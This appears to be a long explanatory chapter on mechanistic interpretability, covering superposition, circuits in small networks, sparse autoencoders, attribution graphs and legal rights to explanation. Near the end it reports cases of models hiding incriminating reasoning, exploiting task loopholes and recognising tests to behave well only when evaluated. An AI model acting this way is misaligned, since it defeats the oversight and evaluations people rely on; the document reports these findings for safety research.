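A verification tool can prove a fact about 10^14 applicants at once because it works from the loan network's parameters. Olah argues that people can learn to read parameters too, much as a programmer can work out what a program does without its source code. If he is right, the number of possible inputs matters much less, because each added input variable increases the number of parameters only slightly.

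### Reading a network like a program

Programmers already understand software with enormous input spaces. A spreadsheet program can open more files than anyone could list, but a programmer can find out how it adds up a column by reading its code. The code describes what the program does with every file, and its length doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the file. Olah points out that a network's parameters are also a finite description of its behaviour. He compares the parameters to a compiled program, the machine instructions that a computer runs, and the activations to the program's memory.

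An instruction such as y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Similarly, an analyst can't interpret a weight of −0.8 that the loan network might have between a first-layer unit and a second-layer unit without knowing what the two units represent. Studying every state of the activations would bring back the curse of dimensionality, since fifty activations with a hundred values each have 10^100 states. Programmers avoid this problem by dividing a computer's memory into variables they can understand separately. Olah concludes that analysts must divide activations in the same way, and that this is arguably the central task of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithm a network runs.

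This argument is weakest where it infers that a finite description is a readable one. Nobody arranges a network's activations for a reader, whereas programmers write source code for other people to read, and even in a compiled program, most bytes of memory hold one thing each.

Some programs may be impossible to read. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that looks for mathematical explanations of what networks do, notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. He describes it as a way to scramble a program so that no fast algorithm can learn more from the code than from running it. If this is possible, a scrambled network would still have a finite list of parameters, but reading them would be hopeless, so Olah's argument can't hold for every possible network. Ordinary training doesn't scramble networks on purpose, so people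 will have to try reading trained networks to find out whether they can. Olah expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program.

### More internal features than units

The simplest way to divide the activations is one unit at a time. Olah thinks functions like ReLU, which act on each unit separately, often encourage networks to dedicate a unit to an internal feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents. But many units respond to several unrelated things.

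One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that involves several units. Suppose part of a network has only two activations, which can be negative, and has to record whether a text mentions volcanoes, tax law or cricket. It could add (1, 0) for volcanoes, (−0.5, 0.87) for tax law and (−0.5, −0.87) for cricket, which are three arrows spaced equally around a circle. To test for a subject, the next layer multiplies each activation by the subject's corresponding number, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero.

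| Text mentions | Activations | Volcano test | Tax test | Cricket test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax law | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cricket | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Volcanoes and tax law | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly for texts with one subject, but a text about all three subjects looks the same as a text about none. If each subject independently appears in 1 per cent of texts, only about 3 texts in 10,000 mention more than one subject, but if each appears in half of all texts, half of the texts mention more than one.

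Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, their main result is that a network can represent more internal features in the same space when each feature is active less often. Elhage and colleagues also argue that language models probably represent more minor public figures than they have units, and that even arbitrarily large models may keep many of their features in superposition.

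Having many dimensions makes superposition easier. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, 10,000 directions chosen at random overlap very little. A test for one direction typically picks up about 3 per cent of another's signal, or about 18 per cent in the worst pair. A layer with 1,000 units could therefore represent 10,000 internal features with fairly little interference if only a few were active at a time.

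An analyst who examines the units one at a time will find them confusing. In the small example, the first activation is positive for volcanoes and negative for tax law and cricket. Superposition doesn't refute Olah's argument, because the analyst can still divide the activations into directions instead of units. But there are only 1,000 units and unlimited possible directions, and nobody has a list of the directions the network uses.

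### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known success in reading a network's parameters involves a small transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and returns the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 and 50, it returns 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. An attention layer combines information from the two numbers, a layer of 512 ReLU units processes the result, and the network then scores each of the 113 possible answers.

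At first, the network memorised the training pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right as well. Nanda and colleagues examined its parameters and activations and found an algorithm that nobody had programmed.

The network places each number on a circle. At frequency 14, the number a sits 14a/113 of a full turn around. Adding 113 to a number adds exactly 14 full turns, so 150 and 37 share the same point. The network then combines the points for a and b into the point for a + b, using identities such as

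cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

where w is the angle for the number 1. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

A single frequency would leave little margin for error, because the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong one scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores close to 1 on all of them. If all five count equally, the right answer's total is 5 and no wrong answer's total is more than 2.6.

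Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. For 433 of the 512 units, they replaced the activation with a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency, and the accuracy stayed the same. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network clearly worse. When they removed everything except the five frequencies, the network's error measure fell by 70 per cent, so the rest was probably leftover noise.

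The result shows that people can sometimes divide a network's activations into parts that they understand. It doesn't show that reading parameters avoids an exponential, because this network has only 12,769 possible inputs, and a table of its answers to all of them would be much shorter than a list of its roughly 226,000 parameters. The researchers also already knew which function the network had learned, because they had chosen it.

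### Corrections to the modular-addition story

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that the circle algorithm is not the only one networks can learn. Networks with a somewhat different design can learn to average the two points and then double the angle of the result. This fails when the two points are opposite each other, because their average is the centre of the circle, which has no angle. Networks often run several imperfect copies of this "pizza" algorithm in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that both algorithms are versions of a more abstract one, based on a theorem about reconstructing a number from its remainders. If so, two different descriptions of the same network could both be correct.

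Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the original explanation by Nanda and colleagues also had a gap. It described what enters and leaves the layer of ReLU units, but not how the units turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues studied this layer in a pizza-type network that works with remainders after division by 59, and found that the layer approximates an integral, much as a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve.

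Each unit responds most strongly to one angle, and it adds to the scores a wave shifted by twice that angle. The units' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over all units comes close to

∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t),

where the integral runs over a full turn. Here s is half the angle for a + b, and t is the angle for a possible answer c. The ⅔ cos(2s − t) on the right is largest when c is correct, so the layer does double the angle.

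This formula let Yip and colleagues bound the layer's error without running it on every pair. They proved that the sum differs from the integral by at most 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. The true difference was 3 to 5 per cent, so the proof explains only part of why the layer works.

They also found that most units have a weaker second frequency, which matters more than its size suggests. Because of it, the pizza algorithm accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, while the original circle algorithm accounted for 98 per cent. The second frequency compensates when the two points are nearly opposite, so an analyst who dismissed it as noise would expect the network to struggle with pairs that it handles well.

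### Scoring an explanation by a proof

Replacing parts of a network with formulas can show that an explanation is roughly right, but not how much of the network it leaves unexplained. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposed a stricter test, in which researchers use the explanation to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation should allow a short proof that the accuracy is high. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but that proof is very long.

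Their networks take a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are 16.8 million such lists, but each network has only about 8,300 parameters, so the parameters are much shorter than a table of answers. The networks use attention and have no ReLU units. They give larger numbers more weight, with 41 getting about 3.4 times as much as 40, and copy the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest number dominates.

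Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks and tried 102 ways of proving their accuracy. The table shows averages for four of them.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also simplify the learned mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without one algebraic trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

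The 34-million-operation proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Roughly, the scores for a list with four different numbers lie between the scores for certain simpler lists. If the network is right about all the simpler lists, it must also be right about the list with four different numbers. The number of operations grows with the square of the list's length. For lists of ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10^18 lists to run, but this proof would take only about six times as many operations.

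This method avoids the exponential, but it relies mostly on the network's design and only slightly on what the network learned. The shorter proofs use more of the learned mechanism. For example, they replace the table of attention weights with a single pattern that depends on the size of each number. But they guarantee a much lower accuracy. Some variants that scale even better proved an accuracy of between 28 and 68 per cent, which is far better than guessing (about 1 in 64) but well below the networks' actual performance, since they are almost always right.

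Gross and colleagues couldn't compress the step that copies the chosen number. They could see that it worked, but they couldn't explain how the network's small matrices produced the copying, so they had to multiply these matrices out in full in their proofs.

A more general obstacle was that every simplification introduces a small error, and a proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way. If a thousand errors of 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.3, but in the worst case they add up to 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention weights separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. The problem would probably be worse in models with many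 layers.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to assess explanations, however researchers arrived at them. But a low score doesn't always mean the explanation is poor. The proofs in the last two rows of the table use the same understanding of the network and take about the same amount of arithmetic, but the algebraic trick doubles the guaranteed accuracy.

### Estimates without sampling

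Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could consider how errors combine typically rather than in the worst case. ARC, which funded their project, is developing arguments of this kind. It wants to estimate how often a network will behave in a particular way by analysing its parameters, without running it on random inputs.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating the three chances separately would take about three million runs, but finding a catastrophe by random testing would take around 10^18.

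ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unexamined inputs resemble the examined ones, though ARC has no formal definition of the term. Suppose a network takes twenty yes/no values, so it has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. Someone runs it on a hundred of those inputs and gets 1 every time. Random sampling would put the average output at 1. A mechanistic estimate would count those hundred results and assume 0 for the rest, which gives an average of about 0.0001, until someone finds a reason in the network's structure for the 1s. ARC wants this caution, which looks absurd for an ordinary function, because it is worried about networks that behave well on nearly every input anyone tries and disastrously on a few others.

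ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for every kind of network, some mechanistic method can match the accuracy of random sampling with about the same amount of computation. The method may need an explanation of the network's structure, but this explanation can be as long as the parameters and as hard to read. Even if true, the conjecture would guarantee accurate estimates of a network's behaviour but not an explanation that a person could follow.

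So far, ARC has reported success mainly with random problems, including untrained networks, whose parameters are still random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) assumes that the inputs follow a bell curve and calculates how each layer changes their distribution. For example, if a ReLU unit's total input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, we can calculate that its average output is about 0.4 without running the network. The method passes averages, variances and the relations between groups of units from one layer to the next. Including larger groups makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

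According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the best versions of the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic on networks with four inner layers of 256 units. They often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not optimised them for real hardware.

Random sampling already avoids the curse of dimensionality for averages, so saving computation there is useful but not a breakthrough. The results for rare events matter more, because random sampling usually misses them. With about as much arithmetic as N random runs, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N with an error of less than 30 per cent.

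Random networks have not learned anything, however, and training can create patterns among large groups of units, which this method ignores. ARC has made progress on networks with one inner layer where only the final set of parameters is trained, but has not solved even that case. It hopes to record a network's structure as it forms during training, which might also avoid the problem of scrambled networks. The ARC researcher who raised that problem says they do not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate.

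### What larger networks would require

People can read some trained networks, and a proof based on a network's structure can be far shorter than a list of its inputs. But each network in these experiments had only one layer and computed a function the researchers already knew. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models contain more and larger algorithms. A model with 70 billion parameters is about 300,000 times the size of their network, so software would have to find most of the internal features and check how they fit together.

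The addition task also has a short rule without exceptions. Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters. This removed the memorised answers once the circle algorithm could replace them. For models of photographs or text, no general rule can replace the memorised rare cases that Feldman described, so training will probably preserve many of them.

In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director writes that nobody can yet use an analysis of how a large language model works to predict how often it will solve simple mathematics problems. He thinks it very likely that every such behaviour has an explanation. But ARC's plan also requires that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the model, and he gives this less than an even chance. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers redundant.

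## How much of a large language model has been explained?

The network that adds on a circle has about 226,000 parameters and performs one task. Researchers now also look for mechanisms inside commercial language models, and they have found some that nobody designed. But they can't give a single percentage for how much of such a model they have explained, because an explanation can score well on any available measure and still leave out something important.

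### What the percentages measure

Most attempts to explain a large language model begin by approximating its activations with parts that people can hope to label. The usual score for an approximation is the share of the activations' variance that it explains. Variance squares the deviations from the average, so large deviations dominate it. Suppose a layer has two activations, one always 100 or −100 and the other always 1 or −1, with both values equally likely in each case. An approximation that gets the first exactly right and always gives 0 for the second explains 99.99 per cent of the variance, even if everything the model does next depends on the second.

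*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, an approximation explained 99.96 per cent of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction. Outside that direction, the approximation left 33 per cent of the variance unexplained. The other models in the study had gaps of at least 12 per cent.

Researchers also score the approximation by putting it in place of the real activations or parameters and measuring the loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the token that comes next. A small rise in the loss can mean that the approximation is much worse than the original model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a small model with a loss of 2.71. One version of their approximation had a loss of 2.84, which the original model had reached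 after 27 per cent of its training.

Neither score measures whether anyone understands the parts. Researchers can also count the prompts (the texts people give a model) for which they find a satisfying explanation, but the result depends on which prompts they try and what they accept as satisfying. Or they can use an explanation to predict what will happen when they change some activations. This tests whether the parts cause the output, but only for the changes they think to try.

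### Sparse autoencoders

A network can represent more internal features than it has units, so researchers need a way to find the directions it uses. A common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. For a list of activations x, it gives each entry i a strength aᵢ, which is zero or positive, and reconstructs x as

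x̂ = c + Σ aᵢdᵢ,

where c is a constant and each dᵢ is a direction of length one. Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute the strengths, to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

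To find out what an entry stands for, an analyst collects texts where its strength is high and looks for what they have in common. If they are all about volcanoes, the analyst labels the entry "volcanoes". The analyst can then add the entry's direction to the activations for another text and see whether the model starts writing about volcanoes.

The penalty can favor dictionary entries for combinations of subjects, even when the network builds those combinations from separate directions. In the earlier example with two activations, a text about volcanoes and tax law produced (0.5, 0.87), the sum of the directions for the two subjects. Describing this with two entries adds a penalty of 2λ. A new entry that points at (0.5, 0.87) adds only λ, so a larger dictionary may well include one for "volcanoes and tax law".

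For similar reasons, one broad entry can split into several narrow ones as the dictionary grows. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that in the extreme case, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every piece of training data. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues found a milder form of this with a related method. They wrote twelve prompts that a commercial model completes with the word "during" and looked for an internal feature active on all twelve. They found none, and larger dictionaries gave narrower features. A larger dictionary explains more of the activations but gives people more parts to understand.

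The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that published figures for how much remains unexplained are hard to compare because they measure different things. In 2024, one well-known set of dictionaries explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in a model's middle layer. When another dictionary from that year, with 16 million entries, replaced a single layer of GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 10 per cent of its training.

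The newer dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) still left about 11 per cent of the variance unexplained at one layer and 15 to 16 per cent at the next. These figures hardly varied over eight training runs, though dictionaries with equal scores may have different entries. It is also unclear whether ever larger dictionaries would close the gap, because the review describes work in which the error seemed to level off above zero, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

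The training method also affects the scores. *ReSAE* (2026) trains dictionaries only on the part of the activations that a simple linear formula can't predict. These dictionaries explained less of the variance than standard ones but preserved the model's predictions better when they replaced several layers at once.

### How a model gets from Dallas to Austin

A dictionary lists parts without showing how they work together. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a way to trace the steps behind a single output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

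The method replaces the model's ordinary units with a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the units' outputs instead of reconstructing activations. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. For each prompt, the researchers add back the transcoder's errors as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from earlier ones.

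With these held fixed, the total input to each internal feature is the sum of contributions from all earlier internal features. Each contribution is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by the weight of its connection. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the prompt to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software keeps only the most influential ones, and people group internal features with similar meanings by hand.

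In the graph for the Dallas prompt, a "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group, and a "capital" group activates a group that promotes naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming groups together activate a group that promotes the word "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips the "Texas" step, as if the model had partly memorised the answer.

A graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in that model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model answered with something that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" group with a "California" group found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned only Dallas, so this is strong evidence that the answer depends on an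 intermediate representation of the state.

A graph small enough to read leaves out a lot. Ameisen and colleagues took the graph for a prompt about an acronym and cut it down to several sizes. The completeness score in the table is the share of the nodes' input that comes from known sources rather than from errors or deleted nodes. Influential nodes count for more in the score.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
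|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This score gives partial credit for each step. A stricter one, the replacement score, counts only paths to the output that start at the prompt rather than at an error. Before any cutting, graphs for a small research model averaged 0.80 on the first score and 0.61 on the second. The gap is about the size one would expect, because two steps in a row that are each 80 per cent accounted for are only 64 per cent accounted for together.

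Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even for those prompts, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that their published examples are a biased sample.

### Why explanations of single prompts don't add up

It is hard to explain the whole model by collecting graphs. The error nodes and attention patterns change with every prompt, so each graph describes a different stand-in for the model. Different internal features can also do the same job in different prompts, as with "during", which makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism.

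Every graph leaves out some of the model's steps. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and it chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that information from option B led to the answer "B", but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct. That step happens in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

The graph also leaves out internal features that stay inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer that are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, an analyst has to notice that these features are inactive. The few inactive features that matter are hard to find among tens of millions. Comparing a prompt about Jordan with one about an invented person helps, but only if the analyst already suspects what to compare.

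Ameisen and colleagues also tried to study the connections between internal features directly, without using prompts. This worked for addition, where the features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into a feature for answers that end in 5. Elsewhere, they found most of the connections hard to understand, partly because some are only interference between features that share units.

The transcoder might also produce the right output in the wrong way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew in advance. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, and the usual penalties for active internal features favored these shortcuts. Evidence that this also happens in real language models is preliminary.

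When Ameisen and colleagues changed some activations, the transcoder predicted the effects reasonably well one layer later, but its errors grew over further layers. The swap to California directly supports the Texas step, but most arrows in most graphs have no such support.

Even if every graph were reliable, there would be too many to read. Lindsey and colleagues say that a researcher can usually get the overall picture from a graph within one or two hours, before any follow-up experiments. At 2,000 working hours a year, one researcher could read 1,000 to 2,000 graphs. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring internal features, groups from five organisations have collaborated to replicate and extend the method. But more researchers would not remove the obstacles to combining their results.

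### Training a network with fewer connections

Training a network to be readable may be easier than explaining one that isn't. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest parameters to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in a thousand was nonzero.

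They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, and that value determines the closing mark. A person can follow the whole circuit in one diagram.

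Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It measures the depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model omit the second bracket. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure that wasn't part of the original task is much better evidence of understanding than a high reconstruction score.

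Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and they chose tasks that looked simple. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so explaining how they handle this one task does not explain what else they do.

The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, which is far too much for them to replace ordinary models. The researchers have not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters, one at a time, but the same approach didn't work on ordinary models. Gao and colleagues translated a change in a sparse model's activations into a change in an ordinary model, which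 then became more likely to write a single quotation mark. They call this result preliminary and think capable models may perform some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

### Splitting up an existing network

Parameter decomposition tries to reduce the number of parts in a network after ordinary training. Bushnaq and colleagues took a language model with 67 million parameters and split its 24 inner matrices into simple pieces. Each piece measures the activations along one direction and writes the result along another, and the pieces add up to the original matrices, apart from a small correction. The method looks for pieces such that, for any given token, most can be removed with almost no change to the output.

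The unnecessary pieces have to be removable in any combination. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both makes no difference but removing only one does, so the method has to count both as necessary. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced an earlier version, which tested random removals in smaller models. The new version also searches for the removals that do the most damage.

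The method found about 10,000 pieces in use, with an average of 205 needed for each token. Many have a recognisable role, such as responding to "there" and "it" when a form of "to be" is likely to follow. The method also seems to avoid splitting. Allowing eight times as many pieces hardly changed the number in regular use, whereas transcoders used nearly all of their dictionary, whatever its size.

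For any one token, 205 pieces are far easier to study than the roughly 28 million parameters in those matrices. But they still form 20,910 pairs that might interact, and the next token may need a different selection of pieces. The decomposition also doesn't make the description of the network much shorter, if at all. Each piece consists of 1,536 to 3,840 numbers, so 10,000 pieces contain 15 to 38 million numbers. The decomposition does arrange the same information better, which may help people more than a shorter description would.

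How faithful the pieces are depends on the test. With all of them in place, the model predicts text as well as the original did after 82 per cent of its training. With only the pieces that the method marks as necessary, this falls to between 8 and 12 per cent. A short search for damaging removals changes the output moderately, but a longer one wrecks it, so the supposedly unnecessary pieces can matter a great deal in some combinations. (Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search wouldn't necessarily be desirable.)

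### Words that the model might say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a way to read part of a model's activations without trying to reduce the whole network to fewer parts. Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal representations that a model could readily put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations affects the chance of every possible token, now or later in the text, and averaged this effect over a thousand prompts. Applying these averages to new activations gives a ranked list of tokens that those activations tend to make the model produce.

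Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model counted to five in its answer, while the method's word lists for its middle layers included "halfway", "done" and "thoughts". The method can therefore reveal information that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers suppressed the representations the method finds, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning, so this part of the activations does matter.

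Most of the model's internal features lie outside this part, and the lists for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The basic method also misses any concept that takes more than one token to write. Even a perfect list of words would not show what the model computes with them. An analyst who saw "debt" and "new job" in a list for Ben's application would know two of the things involved in its refusal, but would not know about the 20 per cent limit.

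A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete guide. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

### Can AI systems do the explaining?

Labelling the 30 million internal features in Haiku's transcoder would take one person 250 working years, at a minute each. Researchers therefore have language models write many of the labels. They also use these models to check whether a feature has a clear meaning. In one test, a model sees several texts that activate the feature and one "intruder" that doesn't, and has to pick out the intruder. Guessing would succeed one time in five. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, after they filtered out weak activations, their pieces did about as well on this test as the features of standard transcoders.

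Finding the intruder shows that the texts have something in common, but not that a label describes it correctly. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that two of their pieces tend to activate just after the first token of a text, a pattern the automated labels had missed. A label based on the words in the examples can easily overlook where those words appear.

People also mislabel a model's internal features. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature represented "the answer ends in 5" when it represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They caught the error because they could check the feature on every sum in the range they were studying. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so a wrong label on a feature for refusal could go unnoticed for much longer.

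Software can also do some of the work on graphs. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes software that groups internal features by how they respond to varied prompts. On two graphs about capital cities, the groups it selected had average scores of 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness. These scores measure how much of the graph the selection keeps, so they don't test the labels. Two graphs on the same subject also provide little evidence about other graphs.

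An AI agent that designed its own experiments could go further than software that follows a fixed procedure. The best way to check its explanations would be to use them to predict what the model will do in a new situation and then test the prediction, as Gao and colleagues did with their account of the bracket circuit. Asking another language model whether an explanation sounds right is a much weaker check. Gao and colleagues suspect that automated work has lacked good parts to build explanations from, and that sparse circuits could supply them. They also expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people may need AI systems to understand them.

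Ameisen and colleagues suggest, in passing, that it may one day be enough for an AI system to understand a model's internal features. Whether that is enough depends on what the explanation is for. An account with millions of parts that only an AI system can survey doesn't give people a complete explanation.

Every part of an airliner has at least one engineer who understands it. If AI systems held all the detailed knowledge of a model, people would understand only summaries of it.

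Summaries could still be very useful. The bank's analyst could ask an AI system whether Ben would have got his loan after a year in his job, then run the loan model to check the answer. To support a claim that no other variable ever matters, the AI system would have to supply a proof that a simple, trusted program could verify. The bank would then have good reason to believe the claim, even if nobody there could follow the proof.

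## What can be relied on without a complete explanation?

Few people who ask for an explanation of a model need to predict its output for every input. Ben wants to appeal the decision to refuse him, and an engineer may only want to know why a model keeps making one mistake. The purpose of an explanation determines how complete it must be and which combinations of inputs it can safely leave out.

### Contesting one decision

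To challenge the bank's decision, Ben needs to know which facts about him led to it, in case any are wrong, and what would have changed it. The bank could tell him that a debt of 12,000 was too high for someone with three months in the job. It could add that it would have approved him with a debt of 7,500, or with the same debt after six months. Two more runs of the model are enough to check these alternatives, so practically all of the 10^20 combinations can stay unexplained. But if Ben suspects that the bank treats a whole group of people unfairly, an explanation of his own case won't help, and someone has to compare decisions across many applicants.

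European law requires roughly this much. Under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, people can ask an organisation that bases a decision on a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". They have this right if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act counts most systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk, so Ben could use this right unless other EU law already gives him an equivalent one.

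The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 86 applies. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a lawyer could argue that the right already applies, or that it has no effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply too.

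An older right in the EU's data protection law already covers many automated decisions. In the 2025 case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company can't meet its duty to explain such a decision by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their personal data would have changed the result. On this reading, a list of the loan network's 3,151 parameters would not count as an explanation, but the sentence about a debt of 7,500 might.

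The impossibility theorems concern a much stricter standard. Suzuki and Wang require a completely faithful explanation to describe the model's whole behaviour and distinguish that model from any other AI system, whereas two banks with quite different models could lawfully give Ben the same explanation. Rao lists as contradictory any regulation that demands "full explainability" without allowing for error. That is fair for sufficiently complex models, but Article 86 makes no such demand. Rao also argues that guidance on financial models in the United States and Singapore may require the impossible, because explanations of credit models would grow exponentially with the number of variables. Explanations grow that fast only for the most irregular functions, and a bank can choose a simpler model.

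Article 86 may require too little. It sets no test of faithfulness, and the phrase "main elements" leaves room for judgement. The bank could mention Ben's debt and leave out his new job, and he would have no way to tell.

### Finding a fault

An engineer looking for a fault needs a clue to where it is and an experiment to confirm it. The rest of the model can stay unexplained, because a reproducible fault is real whatever else the model does.

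In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei describes an exercise at Anthropic, the company he runs. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But they knew there was a flaw to find. An engineer who searches an ordinary model and finds nothing can't tell whether the model has no flaw or the search missed it.

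Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of harmful behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. Researchers used just one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

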